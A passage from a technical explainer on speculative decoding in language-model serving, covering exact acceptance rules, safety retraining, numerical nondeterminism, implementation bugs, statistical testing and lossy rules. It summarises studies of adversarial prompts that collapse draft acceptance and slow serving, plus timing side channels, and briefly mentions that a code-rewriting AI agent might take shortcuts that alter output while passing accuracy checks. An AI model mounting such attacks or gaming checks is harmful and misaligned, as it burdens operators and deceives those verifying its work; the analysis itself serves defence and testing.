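In the refusal example, the residual after the first rejection contains only "Sorry". Suppose a second draft distribution gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.70, "Sure" 0.10 and "The" 0.20. The system then accepts the second candidate only if it is "Sorry", which happens 70% of the time. The probability that the system accepts one of the two candidates is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76, compared with 0.20 for the first alone, and the output is still exact. If the software tested the second candidate against p instead of the residual, it would repeat the error of plain resampling,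 and "Sure" would appear 7.2% of the time instead of 4%.

Many systems arrange their candidates in a tree, in which each alternative has its own continuations. The target model scores the whole tree in one pass, and at most one path through it becomes part of the answer. Exact matching is easy to extend to trees. The software draws a token from p and follows the matching branch if there is one. With "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first two branches, 94% of draws would continue into the tree. The target model does extra work because it has to score every branch, including those that don't become part of the answer.

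Drafting a tree of candidate tokens does not guarantee that a method preserves the target model's distribution. According to Jones and colleagues, the EAGLE methods and the method with a separate draft model preserve it when sampling. Medusa and Hydra, in the versions they ran, do not, because when sampling they accept any candidate to which the target model gives a high enough probability.

The difference appears in the mathematics scores at temperature 1. The four exact methods scored between 19.9% and 20.4%, while Medusa scored 25.0% and Hydra 24.0%. Medusa's and Hydra's scores are closer to the target model's 26.5% at temperature 0, as expected from a rule that favours probable tokens. Their outputs no longer followed the distribution that the user had asked for.

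Checking several positions jointly can also be exact. vLLM Ascend offers one such method, the block verification of Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, as an option for both sampled and fixed drafts.

### When the target model has new safety training

A developer may retrain a deployed model to refuse more harmful requests without changing the draft model. The proof still applies because it holds for every draft distribution q.

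Suppose the draft model in the refusal example used to match the target model perfectly, with both giving "Sure" a probability of 0.80, so the software accepted every draft. After the new training, the target model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90 and "Sure" 0.04. The old draft model still proposes "Sure" 80% of the time, but the software now rejects most of those proposals, and the acceptance rate at this token falls from 1 to 0.20. The output follows the new probabilities from the first request onwards.

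A separate draft model works as well as before wherever retraining didn't change the target model's next-token probabilities. Drafters such as EAGLE-3 and DFlash may lose more speed because they read the target model's internal states, which retraining can change even where those probabilities barely change. A lower acceptance rate after an update is a reason to retrain the drafter, but it doesn't mean that the target model's old behaviour is appearing in the outputs.

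It also follows that retraining the draft model alone can't make a system safer. If an operator trains the draft model to refuse but leaves the target model unchanged, users will still get the target model's answers, but at a different speed.

### Inputs that slow the system down

An attacker can exploit the draft model's influence on speed. Three studies from 2026 tested text that makes the target model reject more drafts when added to a prompt. The target model then needs more passes per token, and the operator pays for the extra passes.

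Jones and colleagues found that their stronger attack reduced the speedup at temperature zero by an average of 12.2% on programming tasks, 18.0% on mathematics and 36.8% on news summaries. The worst case was EAGLE-3 on summaries, where the number of tokens per target pass fell from 5.68 to 1.77. At temperature 1, the same combination was slower than ordinary decoding, running at 0.96 times its speed.

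The answers also got worse. In the worst case at temperature zero, a score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 24.2 to 9.7. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the system with the target model given the same prompt. The added text is part of that prompt, and the target model alone would have responded to it just as badly.

Jones and colleagues also tried to keep the target model's answers close to normal during the attack, using mathematics problems and four drafting methods. In all but one of the combinations they tested, this restored 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy, but also 66% to 95% of the lost tokens per pass. Most of the slowdown therefore came from pushing the target model into unusual text that the drafter could not predict. The exception was an attack on the separate draft model, which still cut tokens per pass by 12% to 16%. The draft model reads the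 added text itself, so an attacker can mislead it without disturbing the target model much.

*Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a slowdown that users would not notice. On mathematics problems, the average time per answer rose from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. Block verification gave no protection, with times rising from 25.39 to 41.83 seconds and accuracy unchanged at 82.5%.

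The same added text did more visible damage on programming tasks, where the share of correct programs fell from 82.9% to 68.3%. Answers took 142% longer to generate, but tokens per second fell by only 30.5%, which implies that the answers were about two-thirds longer. Much of the delay therefore came from the target model writing longer answers, rather than from rejected drafts.

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Mistletoe* that their attack roughly halved the speedup while preserving text quality. Their measurements cast doubt on the claim about quality. In a detailed test with EAGLE-3, the speedup fell from 5.47 to 1.83, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 2.5 to 49.2.

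The tasks in these studies were mathematics, programming, summaries and general conversation, so the results provide little evidence about refusals. In any case, an exact rule would give the attacker no additional way to change refusals through the draft model. The added text could make the target model more or less likely to refuse, as any change to a prompt might, but the effect would be the same without speculative decoding.

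Timing can also reveal information. Jones and colleagues cite Carlini and Nasr, who found that an outsider can learn something about a user's query from the delays that speculative decoding and similar techniques produce. They also cite Wei and colleagues, who showed that when a system retrieves its drafts from a stored collection of text, the pattern of accepted and rejected drafts can expose parts of that collection. An exact acceptance rule preserves the distribution of the text but does not hide how long each part took to arrive.

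## Why can the text still differ on real hardware?

The proof treats p, the target model's next-token distribution, as one exact set of numbers. Real processors round at almost every step, and the rounding can depend on how many tokens they process at once. A target model that scores five tokens together may therefore compute slightly different probabilities than it would one token at a time. At temperature zero, this difference occasionally changes the text.

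### The order of addition

Computers store a language model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add those numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

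A pass through a language model consists largely of long sums. The programs that compute them on a graphics chip, called *kernels*, divide the work in whichever way is fastest. Each core can handle whole sums when there are many tokens to process, but when there are few, a kernel may split one sum across several cores and combine the partial totals, which changes the order of addition.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the result of a matrix multiplication for a single row changed when the chip processed that row together with 2,047 others. Repeating one multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results, so parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order do not explain the variation, though people often blame them.

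Speculative decoding changes the amount of work in each pass, because checking four draft tokens gives the target model five new tokens per request instead of the one it gets in ordinary decoding. Other users' traffic also changes the amount of work, because a server processes many requests in one batch. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on making language models' output reproducible, lists speculative decoding, batching and cache management as choices that should affect only performance but can alter results.

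### One near-tie, step by step

A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. At temperature 1, the gap between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a gap of 0.01 makes the higher-scoring token about 1% more likely than the other.

Suppose that after "The weather today is", the target model gives "sunny" a logit of 14.01 and "cold" 14.00 when it processes one token at a time. If the two words share 80% of the probability, "sunny" has 40.2% and "cold" 39.8%. When the model processes five tokens in one pass, rounding changes the logits to 14.00 and 14.02, so "sunny" has 39.6% and "cold" 40.4%. Greedy decoding picks the more likely word, which is now "cold". Every later token depends on that word, so the two answers can become completely different without any further rounding error.

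*Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by vLLM contributor monishver11, describes a case from an automatic test that compares greedy output with and without a draft model. The two runs agreed for about 80 tokens. The draft model then proposed three more, which the target model scored in a four-token pass. The target model accepted two and replaced the third with token 20400. Without a draft, the same target model produced the same two tokens one at a time, then chose token 4324. In both runs, the differing token was the target model's top choice.

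In another failure, the speculative run produced token 1490 where the ordinary run produced token 4728. After the contributor fixed one of the kernels involved, the speculative run produced 4728 and the ordinary run produced 1490 after the same words, as one would expect if the two tokens were nearly tied.

### How large the differences are

Chordiya ran a quantised target model (one with its weights stored at reduced precision) on Metal, Apple's graphics software, without speculative decoding. Processing the last tokens of a text in a batch of five instead of one at a time shifted logits by up to about 0.1. This changed the top token where the two highest probabilities were between 0.0018 and 0.0058 apart. On an ordinary processor with 32-bit numbers, greedy output was identical with and without a draft model on all five prompts, for up to 200 tokens each.

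Van den Bosch (2026), in *Text Speeding Itself Up*, ran a larger comparison on Mistral-7B, using three drafting methods that copy or recombine earlier text. Of 2,700 greedy outputs of 100 tokens each, 94% were identical to those from ordinary decoding. The other 161 diverged at only 47 distinct points, because a prompt that diverged did so at the same place and to the same token, whichever drafter was used.

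At those 47 points, the top two logits were at most 0.023 apart, and in 25 cases they were exactly equal. The median gap over all positions was 3.0. About 330 of the 30,000 positions (1.1%) had a gap of 0.023 or less, so most near-ties did not cause a divergence.

In *SpecPilot*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps with newer models and drafters. Where speculative and ordinary greedy output first differed, the log-probabilities of the two tokens were at most 0.232 nats apart, so one token was at most 26% more likely than the other. The gaps may be larger partly because many of Li and colleagues' models used 16-bit numbers with only 8 significant binary digits, while Van den Bosch used 16-bit numbers with 11.

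The amount of text that changes after the first different token varies. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six new requests a second. The two answers often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but then usually diverged again almost immediately. In van den Bosch's shorter outputs, two-thirds of the diverging pairs later shared a run of at least eight tokens.

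### What different text shows about the distribution

In the weather example, rounding lowered the probability of "sunny" from 40.2% to 39.6%. At temperature 1, that would change about six answers in 1,000. At temperature zero it changes all of them, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, even if its lead is tiny. A greedy mismatch is therefore a real failure to reproduce the text, but it may come from a very small change in the probabilities. Rounding could also switch a reply to a harmful request between refusal and compliance if the target model gave the two almost equal probabilities at the start of the reply.

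Chordiya's largest shifts also change sampling probabilities by only a limited amount. If every logit at a position moved by 0.1 in the worst direction, the probability of any set of tokens would change by at most about five percentage points at temperature 1. Small changes can add up over a long answer, so on real hardware the two distributions are very close but not identical.

Even with rounding, the acceptance rule reproduces whatever distribution the target model's pass computes, because the proof holds for any target distribution p and any draft distribution q. Rounding changes p slightly, but it doesn't mix in q. Van den Bosch found that different draft models led to the same divergences, which fits this explanation. The acceptance calculation also involves rounding, so Chordiya's software does it in 32-bit precision.

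Sampled text varies from run to run anyway, so a difference is even weaker evidence of a fault. Fixing the random seed does not solve this, because ordinary decoding uses random numbers only to pick tokens, while the standard speculative rule also uses them to draft, accept and replace tokens. The same seed can therefore lead to different answers from the same distribution. A fair comparison needs many samples. Chordiya drew about 9,200 tokens by each method with the quantised Metal target and found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared.

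Ordinary servers also give different greedy answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 greedy answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Qwen3-235B and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A comparison between speculative and ordinary decoding on a busy server would include differences like these.

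Such changes may have little effect on average scores. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a Qwen3 model the same 1,319 mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The effect on accuracy may be larger for models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can change these models' chains of reasoning and affect their accuracy.

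Getting identical text under greedy decoding does not show that sampling is correct. The greedy check doesn't use the draft probabilities, the residual distribution or random numbers, so errors in any of these can go unnoticed. For example, a faulty rule that replaces rejected tokens by sampling from the target distribution p instead of the residual still gives the right text at temperature zero.

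### Checking with a low-precision model

Rounding differences between batch sizes arise even when the target model's weights stay the same. Some systems save time by checking drafts with a lower-precision copy of those weights. This is a larger change, because reordering a sum affects only its last digits, while lowering the precision changes the numbers being added in every pass. Li and colleagues warn that a low-precision check can change tokens even where the target model gives one token a much higher probability than any other.

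Their own system includes a low-precision check that reads 8 bits of each weight instead of 16. It keeps the sign and approximate size but drops the last four binary digits, which can alter a weight by up to about 6%. Over 104,000 positions, its top token matched that of the full-precision model 98.3% of the time. (The remaining 1.7% includes near-ties as well as larger disagreements.)

The low-precision check selects a promising run of draft tokens, which the target model then checks again with its full weights. Only tokens that pass this second check become part of the answer, so the final text still follows the target model, apart from ordinary rounding differences. If the system accepted tokens after the low-precision check alone, it would reproduce the low-precision model's outputs instead. When an operator has chosen to deploy a low-precision target model, that model's outputs are the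 ones to preserve.

### What vLLM guarantees

vLLM's documentation separates three questions that the word "lossless" can run together. *Theoretical losslessness* concerns the sampling method, which preserves the target distribution up to the precision of the hardware. *Algorithmic losslessness* concerns vLLM's implementation, which its developers check with the two tests described earlier, one for sampling and one for greedy text. The third question is whether the computed log-probabilities remain stable from run to run, and vLLM does not currently guarantee this.

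A system can implement a correct acceptance rule without errors and still give different text for the same prompt. vLLM's documentation lists numerical precision and batch size as possible reasons. Tests of vLLM's code can catch software errors, but the target model's probabilities can still change with the batch.

### Making the text reproducible

The most direct remedy is to write *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For speculative decoding, the order must also stay the same when the target model processes several tokens from one request. Thinking Machines Lab met both conditions by writing kernels that always divide each sum in the same way, including the sums over earlier text in attention. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with these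 kernels and 26 seconds with vLLM's normal ones.

vLLM and SGLang have both adopted the approach. vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* page, and its developers' task list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, has speculative decoding support under "nice to have", with a note that it might be hard. The failing test that monishver11 investigated was running in this mode. Two operations had escaped it: the final calculation of the logits and a normalisation step that vLLM's compiler had replaced with its own version. The test passed consistently once the contributor had corrected both.

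Making output reproducible can slow generation substantially, because the fixed method is often not the fastest. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on large sets of requests. The mode also applies to the whole batch. In one test, the total throughput of 11 requests fell from 931 tokens a second to 415 when one of them needed reproducible output.

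Their alternative, LLM-42, borrows the draft-and-check structure of speculative decoding. The target model generates tokens with its normal fast kernels, then processes them again in a fixed-size window so the additions always happen in the same order. The software treats a mismatch like a rejected draft token. It also overwrites the stored record of the text with values from the checking pass, because small errors in that record could affect later tokens.

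Only requests that need reproducible text go through this check. In the 11-request test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. The output is the same from run to run, but at near-ties it can differ from the output of decoding one token at a time, because it matches the fixed-window calculation.

LLM-42 is less attractive when every request needs the check. Gond and colleagues still found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their large-batch tests, but SGLang's mode has since become much faster. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size. In its tests, LLM-42 was slower than both padding and batch-invariant kernels when every request needed the check.

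Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes only the settings that would otherwise vary with the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The tests varied the other requests in the batch, the tested request's position in it and how much of its prompt was already in memory.

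Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip, but it needs more memory. Van den Bosch could not repeat the Mistral-7B comparison with 32-bit numbers because the model would not fit in the computer's 32 GB of memory.

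## How do software errors break the guarantee, and how can they be detected?

Rounding only slightly changes the target model's probabilities, whereas a programming error can let the draft model influence the output. This happens, for example, when the software checks a draft token against the wrong numbers or fails to erase one it has rejected. The error may not noticeably change the server's speed.

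### What the code has to get right

The target model's pass over the draft returns one distribution per position, and the software has to pair each distribution with the right token. Chordiya calls a mismatch here the classic off-by-one error in speculative decoders. A shift of one place would make the software judge the first draft token by the probabilities meant for the second.

Both models also keep a stored record of the text so far, called the *KV cache*, and the software must remove rejected tokens from it. Suppose the draft model opens an answer with "Sure" and the software replaces it with "Sorry". If "Sure" stayed in the cache, it could still affect how the target model continues, even though the user would never see it. Chordiya's tests add and remove tokens in various sequences, then check that the model gives the same logits as when it processes the remaining text from scratch.

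Each token number must also stand for the same token in both models. Chordiya's software compares the two vocabularies directly where it can. When the models run in different programs, it converts token numbers to text and back. Developers may pad the models' output layers to different widths even when the vocabularies are the same, so the software uses the narrower width.

An implementation must apply decoding settings to the target distribution before the acceptance test. Besides temperature, these include *top-k*, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and *top-p*, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability. vLLM's sampling code applies both, along with word bans and repetition penalties. Repetition penalties depend on the preceding text, so at each draft position the code also counts the earlier draft tokens.

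In March 2025, LiuXiaoxuanPKU (2025), in *[V1] [Spec Decode] Support random sampling for spec decode*, planned to disable speculation in vLLM for requests that used top-k or top-p, because the correct acceptance rule seemed unclear. Another developer pointed out that Leviathan and colleagues had already described the solution, which is to adjust the distribution first and then use the ordinary rule. vLLM's later code does this, although an outdated comment in the same file describes the two settings as unsupported.

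Mishandling zeros can also break the guarantee. vLLM accepts a draft token if p/q, the target model's probability for the token divided by the draft model's, is at least as large as a random number between 0 and 1. A banned token has p = 0, so it would pass if the random number were exactly 0. vLLM draws these numbers with 64-bit precision because exact zeros occur too often at 32 bits. If the recorded q is zero, the ratio can become infinite, and a simple implementation would always accept the token, but vLLM rejects it.

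### When the recorded draft probability is wrong

The acceptance test also needs q, the probability with which the draft model actually chose the token. In the refusal example, the server could record the wrong values for q, perhaps by taking them from another request.

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, p | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Draft model, actual q | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
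| Draft model, recorded q | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of passing if drafted | 1 | 0.133 | 0.30 |
| Drafted and kept | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.030 |
| Added as a replacement | 0.763 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.030 |

The software calculates as if the draft model proposes "Sure" 30% of the time, so it accepts 0.04/0.30 of those drafts. The draft model actually proposes it 80% of the time, so the correct share is 0.04/0.80. As a result, "Sure" opens 10.7% of answers instead of 4%. The extra "Sure" openings come from the draft model, so this error could let an unsafe draft model make a safety-trained system comply more often.

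For any token whose recorded q is at least as large as p, the error multiplies its output probability by actual q divided by recorded q. This factor is 0.80/0.30, or 2.67, for "Sure" and 0.5 for "The". If the server recorded a probability of 0.04 or less for "Sure", it would accept every draft of that token, and 80% of answers would open with it. If the server instead recorded too high a probability for compliant openings, they would be rarer than they should be.

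The text would still be fluent, but the fault would show up in the server's own records. If the recorded q were correct, the acceptance rate would be 0.50 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.60, but the actual rate would be 0.237. "Sure" would also be proposed about 30 times in 100 drafts, give or take 5, but the actual count would be about 80. Checks like these need far fewer samples than comparing finished answers.

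### Corrupted output in batches

Some errors are much cruder. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (Zhang, Dey and colleagues, 2025) audits programs that apply speculative decoding to several requests at once. Two published research implementations, BSP and DSD, had competitive reported speeds but could produce garbled text. Given the prompt "The weather today is", the target model alone continued "not as bad as it was yesterday", while BSP repeated the word "not" and DSD began with symbols that stand for unknown tokens.

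The main cause was that texts in a batch grow at different rates. In one round, the software may accept four draft tokens for one request and none for another. Many programs store a batch as a rectangular table with one row per text, so after each round they have to pad the shorter rows again, shift each text's stored record to match, and renumber the positions that the target model uses to work out word order. BSP and DSD did not keep the padding, records and positions consistent with one another.

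Both programs also had errors that would corrupt a single request. BSP left rejected tokens in the stored record. DSD took the extra token at the end of a fully accepted draft from the draft model instead of the target model. With four draft tokens per round and an acceptance rate of 0.8, the software accepts the whole draft in 41% of rounds, and a round yields 3.36 tokens on average. DSD's error would therefore make about one output token in eight an unchecked choice by the draft model.

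Zhang and colleagues wrote two corrected versions. EQSPEC realigns the batch after every round, while EXSPEC groups texts of equal length to avoid most of that work. The table gives the percentage of greedy outputs identical to the target model's when it decodes one request at a time without a draft.

| Four requests per batch | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft model | 53.8 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
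| EQSPEC | 92.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 |
| EXSPEC | 90.8 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| BSP | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| DSD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The corrected versions matched on 90.8% to 97.3% of outputs, counting the tests with one request at a time. Speculation may not have caused the remaining differences, since batching without a draft model also changed some of the text. A separate test on vLLM supports rounding as the explanation. On H100 chips with batch-invariant kernels, speculative decoding in batches reproduced all 80 reference outputs. Without those kernels, it reproduced 62 and ordinary batched decoding reproduced 66.

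Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each output came before the first difference, to help locate the fault. For DSD the average was never above 8.1%, which suggested an error present from the start. For BSP the figure reached 39.7% in one test, because its stored record went wrong gradually. Exact comparison was much more informative than ROUGE, which measures word overlap and can still give repetitive nonsense a reasonably good score.

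Correct alignment is slow in this layout. EQSPEC's realignment took up to nearly 40% of the running time, and the share grew with batch size. vLLM and SGLang avoid the padding by storing texts of different lengths end to end, though they must still number positions correctly and clear rejected tokens. The audit therefore found serious faults in research code but not in the programs most operators use.

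### Three changes in vLLM

vLLM's history includes subtler cases, in which the developers' descriptions don't always settle whether a change affected the distribution or only the speed. In April 2025, WoosukKwon (2025), in *[V1][Spec Decode] Always use argmax for sampling draft tokens*, made the draft model propose its most likely token at every temperature. The reason was record-keeping. vLLM drafts tokens in one step and checks them in a later one, and in the meantime it may postpone or cancel the request. With sampled drafts, it would have to store a full set of draft probabilities until it needed them.

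A token that the draft model always proposes has q = 1, so its draft probability doesn't need to be recorded. After the change, vLLM's drafting code takes the top-scoring token at each position, and the acceptance code sets q to 1 when it receives no draft probabilities. The acceptance code therefore keeps a draft token x with probability p(x), which is the exact rule for fixed drafts. The only drawback is lower speed. At temperature 0.7, WoosukKwon measured 2.89 tokens per target pass with top-token drafts and 3.25 with drafts sampled at the same temperature.

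WoosukKwon also reported a bug in the earlier code, which sampled draft tokens at random but ignored their probabilities during the check. The acceptance code implies that this bug is milder than the leak in the table above, because it lowers the acceptance rate from 20% to 12.8% but leaves the output distribution at p. The code treats whichever token the draft model proposes as a fixed draft, and the rule for fixed drafts gives p for any token, so the overall output is also p however often the draft model proposes each token.

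This argument holds only if the replacement step uses the same q as the acceptance test and so also treats the draft token as certain, as it must for drafts copied from earlier text. If the software used q = 1 in the test but the draft model's real probabilities in the replacement step, the output would be 96.2% "Sorry", 3.2% "Sure" and 0.6% "The".

vLLM still used this fallback in early 2026. A forum thread with RunLLM (2026), an automated assistant for vLLM users, contains code from January that passes no draft probabilities to the sampler. bedeks (2026), in *[Bugfix][Spec Decode] Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*, found that this happened even when an operator chose the "probabilistic" mode, which should use them. With the probabilities supplied, the acceptance rate for a pair of small Qwen3 models rose from about 0.22 to 0.45. By the same argument, the missing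 probabilities had cost speed without biasing the output.

The repair makes a new error possible, because the server now has to keep each request's draft probabilities and match them to that request again after the batch is reordered. A mismatch would give the sampler the wrong values of q, so bedeks added a test that reorders requests and checks that the sampler receives the right probabilities.

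The third change does deliberately alter the distribution. TheEpicDolphin (2026), in *[Model Runner V2] Enable forcing a specific acceptance rate during rejection sampling*, added a "synthetic" mode to vLLM's settings for testing speed at a fixed acceptance rate. AMD's *Forced acceptance length* explains the equivalent setting in its serving program, ATOM. The software keeps draft tokens with preset probabilities, without comparing them with the target model's distribution. To average 3.78 tokens per target pass with seven draft tokens, it always keeps the first two, keeps the third 78% of the time and never keeps the rest.

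In the refusal example, the first draft token would always be accepted, so "Sure" would open 80% of answers. AMD warns that the generated text is not the model's output and that nobody should evaluate accuracy in this mode. ATOM also prints a warning when it starts. vLLM uses its "strict" method by default, so an operator has to turn the synthetic mode on. An operator who left it on by mistake would be unlikely to notice from the performance figures, because the mode is designed to make them look realistic. AMD's example run aimed for 3.78 tokens per pass and achieved 3.77.

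### Testing the rule, the decoder and the model

Chordiya tested for errors at three levels. The first was a simulation of 50,000 trials on made-up distributions, which checks the acceptance and replacement formulas. The simulation supplies p and q itself, so it cannot show whether a running server would supply the right ones.

At the second level, Chordiya ran the whole decoding loop with *mock models*, which are fixed tables of probabilities over 48 tokens. Their correct behaviour is known, and they take little compute to run many times. Chordiya generated 1,000 texts with a draft and 1,000 without, then compared how often each token appeared using a *chi-squared test*, which adds up the squared differences between two sets of counts after scaling each by the size expected from chance. The statistic was 67.0 with 47 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.029, meaning that two identical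 systems would differ at least this much about 3% of the time.

Chordiya set the threshold for failure at 0.01, so the test passed, but it would have failed at the more common threshold of 0.05. One such result among the six p-values that Chordiya reports for sampling is not alarming, because the chance of at least one value this low would be about 16% if the tests were independent and nothing was wrong. Repeating the test with new random seeds would be an easy way to find out more.

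At the third level, Chordiya ran real models on 100 ordinary prompts at temperature 1. This produced 9,209 tokens with speculative decoding and 9,214 without. After grouping rare tokens together, the chi-squared value was 162.5 with 200 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of 0.976. Two identical systems would average about 200 on this measure, so there was no sign of a difference. (The p-value is not the probability that the systems are identical. It is also only approximate, because the test assumes independent tokens, while each token in an answer depends on the ones before it.)

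Pooled token counts can hide an error that affects only a few important tokens. Suppose a fault records q wrongly only for the first token of each answer, and these tokens make up 1% of the total. If all 100 prompts are harmful requests like the one in the example, "Sure" would open about 11 answers instead of 4, and "The" would open about 3 instead of 6. Even if these words appeared nowhere else, the differences would add only about 4 to the chi-squared value, which varies by about 20 by chance.

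The counts also omit context, so a system that said "Sure" more often to harmful requests and less often to harmless ones could have the same totals as before. Chordiya decoded one request at a time, so these tests could not have revealed the batch errors that Zhang and colleagues found. To detect those errors, a test has to run under realistic load, with requests joining and leaving the batch.

vLLM's two standard tests leave a similar gap. The sampling test covers only the sampler, and the greedy test of the complete system never uses q, so an error in passing draft probabilities to the sampler could escape both.

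### Checking tokens instead of scores

Developers often rely on benchmark scores, which are a weak test. Before adding random sampling to vLLM, LiuXiaoxuanPKU compared accuracy on school mathematics problems with and without speculation. At temperature zero, accuracy was 79% without speculation and 77% with it. At temperature 1, it was 63% without and 62% with. Correct code could produce these results, but so could many different faults. Even with all 1,319 problems in the benchmark, two identical systems could easily differ by three points at temperature 1.

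Li and colleagues needed a stricter test because their system uses AI agents to rewrite decoding software for speed, and an agent might find a shortcut that changes the text without measurably lowering accuracy. Their test, *token forcing*, feeds each finished output back through the target model and checks whether every token was the model's top choice given the text before it. An early difference therefore doesn't make all later tokens count as errors, as it can when whole texts are compared.

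Even the unmodified system failed this check on 0.72% of tokens, nearly all of them near-ties. Li and colleagues therefore reject a new version only if its mismatch rate exceeds the original's by more than half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, or if it has significantly more large mismatches. To try out the test, they made faulty systems that favoured every seventh token in the vocabulary after the first 2,048 tokens of an answer. These faults changed benchmark accuracy too little to distinguish from chance, but token forcing is sensitive to such faults. Token forcing works only for greedy decoding, so it cannot check whether a server records q correctly.

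### How many answers a safety comparison needs

Operators can also compare refusals directly, but rare failures require large samples. Suppose the target model alone complies with 1% of harmful requests, and a software error raises this to 2%. Let a and b be the two compliance rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each system must produce about

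n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/(b − a)²

independent answers. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.02, this is 7.84 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 answers from each system. The expected result would be 23 compliant answers from one and 46 from the other. With only 100 answers each, the expected counts would be one and two, which nobody could tell apart from chance.

The number of answers needed to detect a change depends heavily on its size. In the example, the wrongly recorded probabilities raise compliance from 4% to 10.7%, and detecting that would take about 240 answers from each system. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 from each.

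The answers also have to be independent. At temperature zero, repeating a prompt mostly reproduces the same answer and adds no information. At higher temperatures, 100 answers to each of 23 prompts would give 2,300 samples but mainly measure behaviour on those 23 prompts. Detecting a fault that appears only in long conversations or full batches would require samples from those conditions.

If the first token settles whether an answer complies, the target model's probabilities can reduce the number of answers needed. The software adds up the probabilities that the target model gave to compliant openings and compares the total with the number of compliant openings that appeared. Because the expected rate is then known, about 1,000 answers would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, instead of 4,600 across two systems. The probabilities should come from a separate run of the target model,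 because a server with a corrupted cache would compute them incorrectly.

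## Which faster acceptance rules give up the guarantee?

In the refusal example, the exact rule keeps only 20% of drafts for the first token, and no other exact check of a single draft token can keep more. A developer who wants more speed can test extra candidates or check several positions jointly, but both methods have limits, beyond which keeping more drafts changes the output distribution. Researchers call rules that change it *lossy*.

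The argument for lossy rules is that most uses don't require exactness. Hao and Mou (2026) point out in *Cactus* that operators already change the distribution when they set the temperature or top-k. The exact rule can also reject a good token only because the draft model was overconfident. If the target model gives "begin" a probability of 50% and the draft model gives it 90%, the rule rejects "begin" four out of every nine times it is drafted. But the probabilities alone don't show whether a substitution is usually harmless, like "begin" for "start", or can reverse an answer, like "Sure" for "Sorry".

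*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the distribution that each of the main lossy rules produces. Most of these rules either blend the target and draft distributions or accept any token from an allowed set. The refusal percentages below are illustrative and come from applying the paper's formulas to the three-token example, not from measurements.

### Mixing the two distributions

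The simplest lossy rule runs the ordinary test against a mixture, λp + (1 − λ)q, instead of against p. The single-token proof works for any target distribution, so the output follows the mixture exactly. With λ = 0.8, the probability of "Sorry" falls from 90% to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 74%, and that of "Sure" rises from 4% to 19.2%. (If the draft model were the safer of the two, the same rule would produce more refusals.)

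Sampling from this mixture is equivalent to drawing each token from the target model with 80% probability and from the draft model otherwise. The chance that the first ten tokens all come from the target model is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. So an answer that opens with "Sorry" still has many later points where it could stop refusing.

A method called CoS uses one fixed weight throughout, while DIVERSED trains a small component to choose the weight from the context. Fuzzy speculative decoding keeps the draft model's token if p and q are closer than a set threshold, and otherwise draws from p. In the refusal example, the total variation distance is 0.80, so any lower threshold would leave the output at p. Where the models are closer than the threshold, the threshold limits the change. For example, if they were within a threshold of 0.1, the probability of "Sure" at that position could rise from 4%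 to at most 14%.

### Lenience

Lenience, which Leviathan and colleagues proposed alongside the exact rule, multiplies q by a factor ℓ between 0 and 1 before comparing it with p. The software keeps a draft token x with probability min(1, p(x)/(ℓ × q(x))) and draws replacements from the usual residual distribution.

When the draft model proposes "Sure", setting ℓ = 0.5 raises the chance of acceptance from 5% to 10%. The draft model proposes "Sure" 80% of the time, so 8% of answers begin with it. The rule now always accepts "The", which begins 10% of answers. "Sorry" replaces every rejected draft and begins the remaining 82%.

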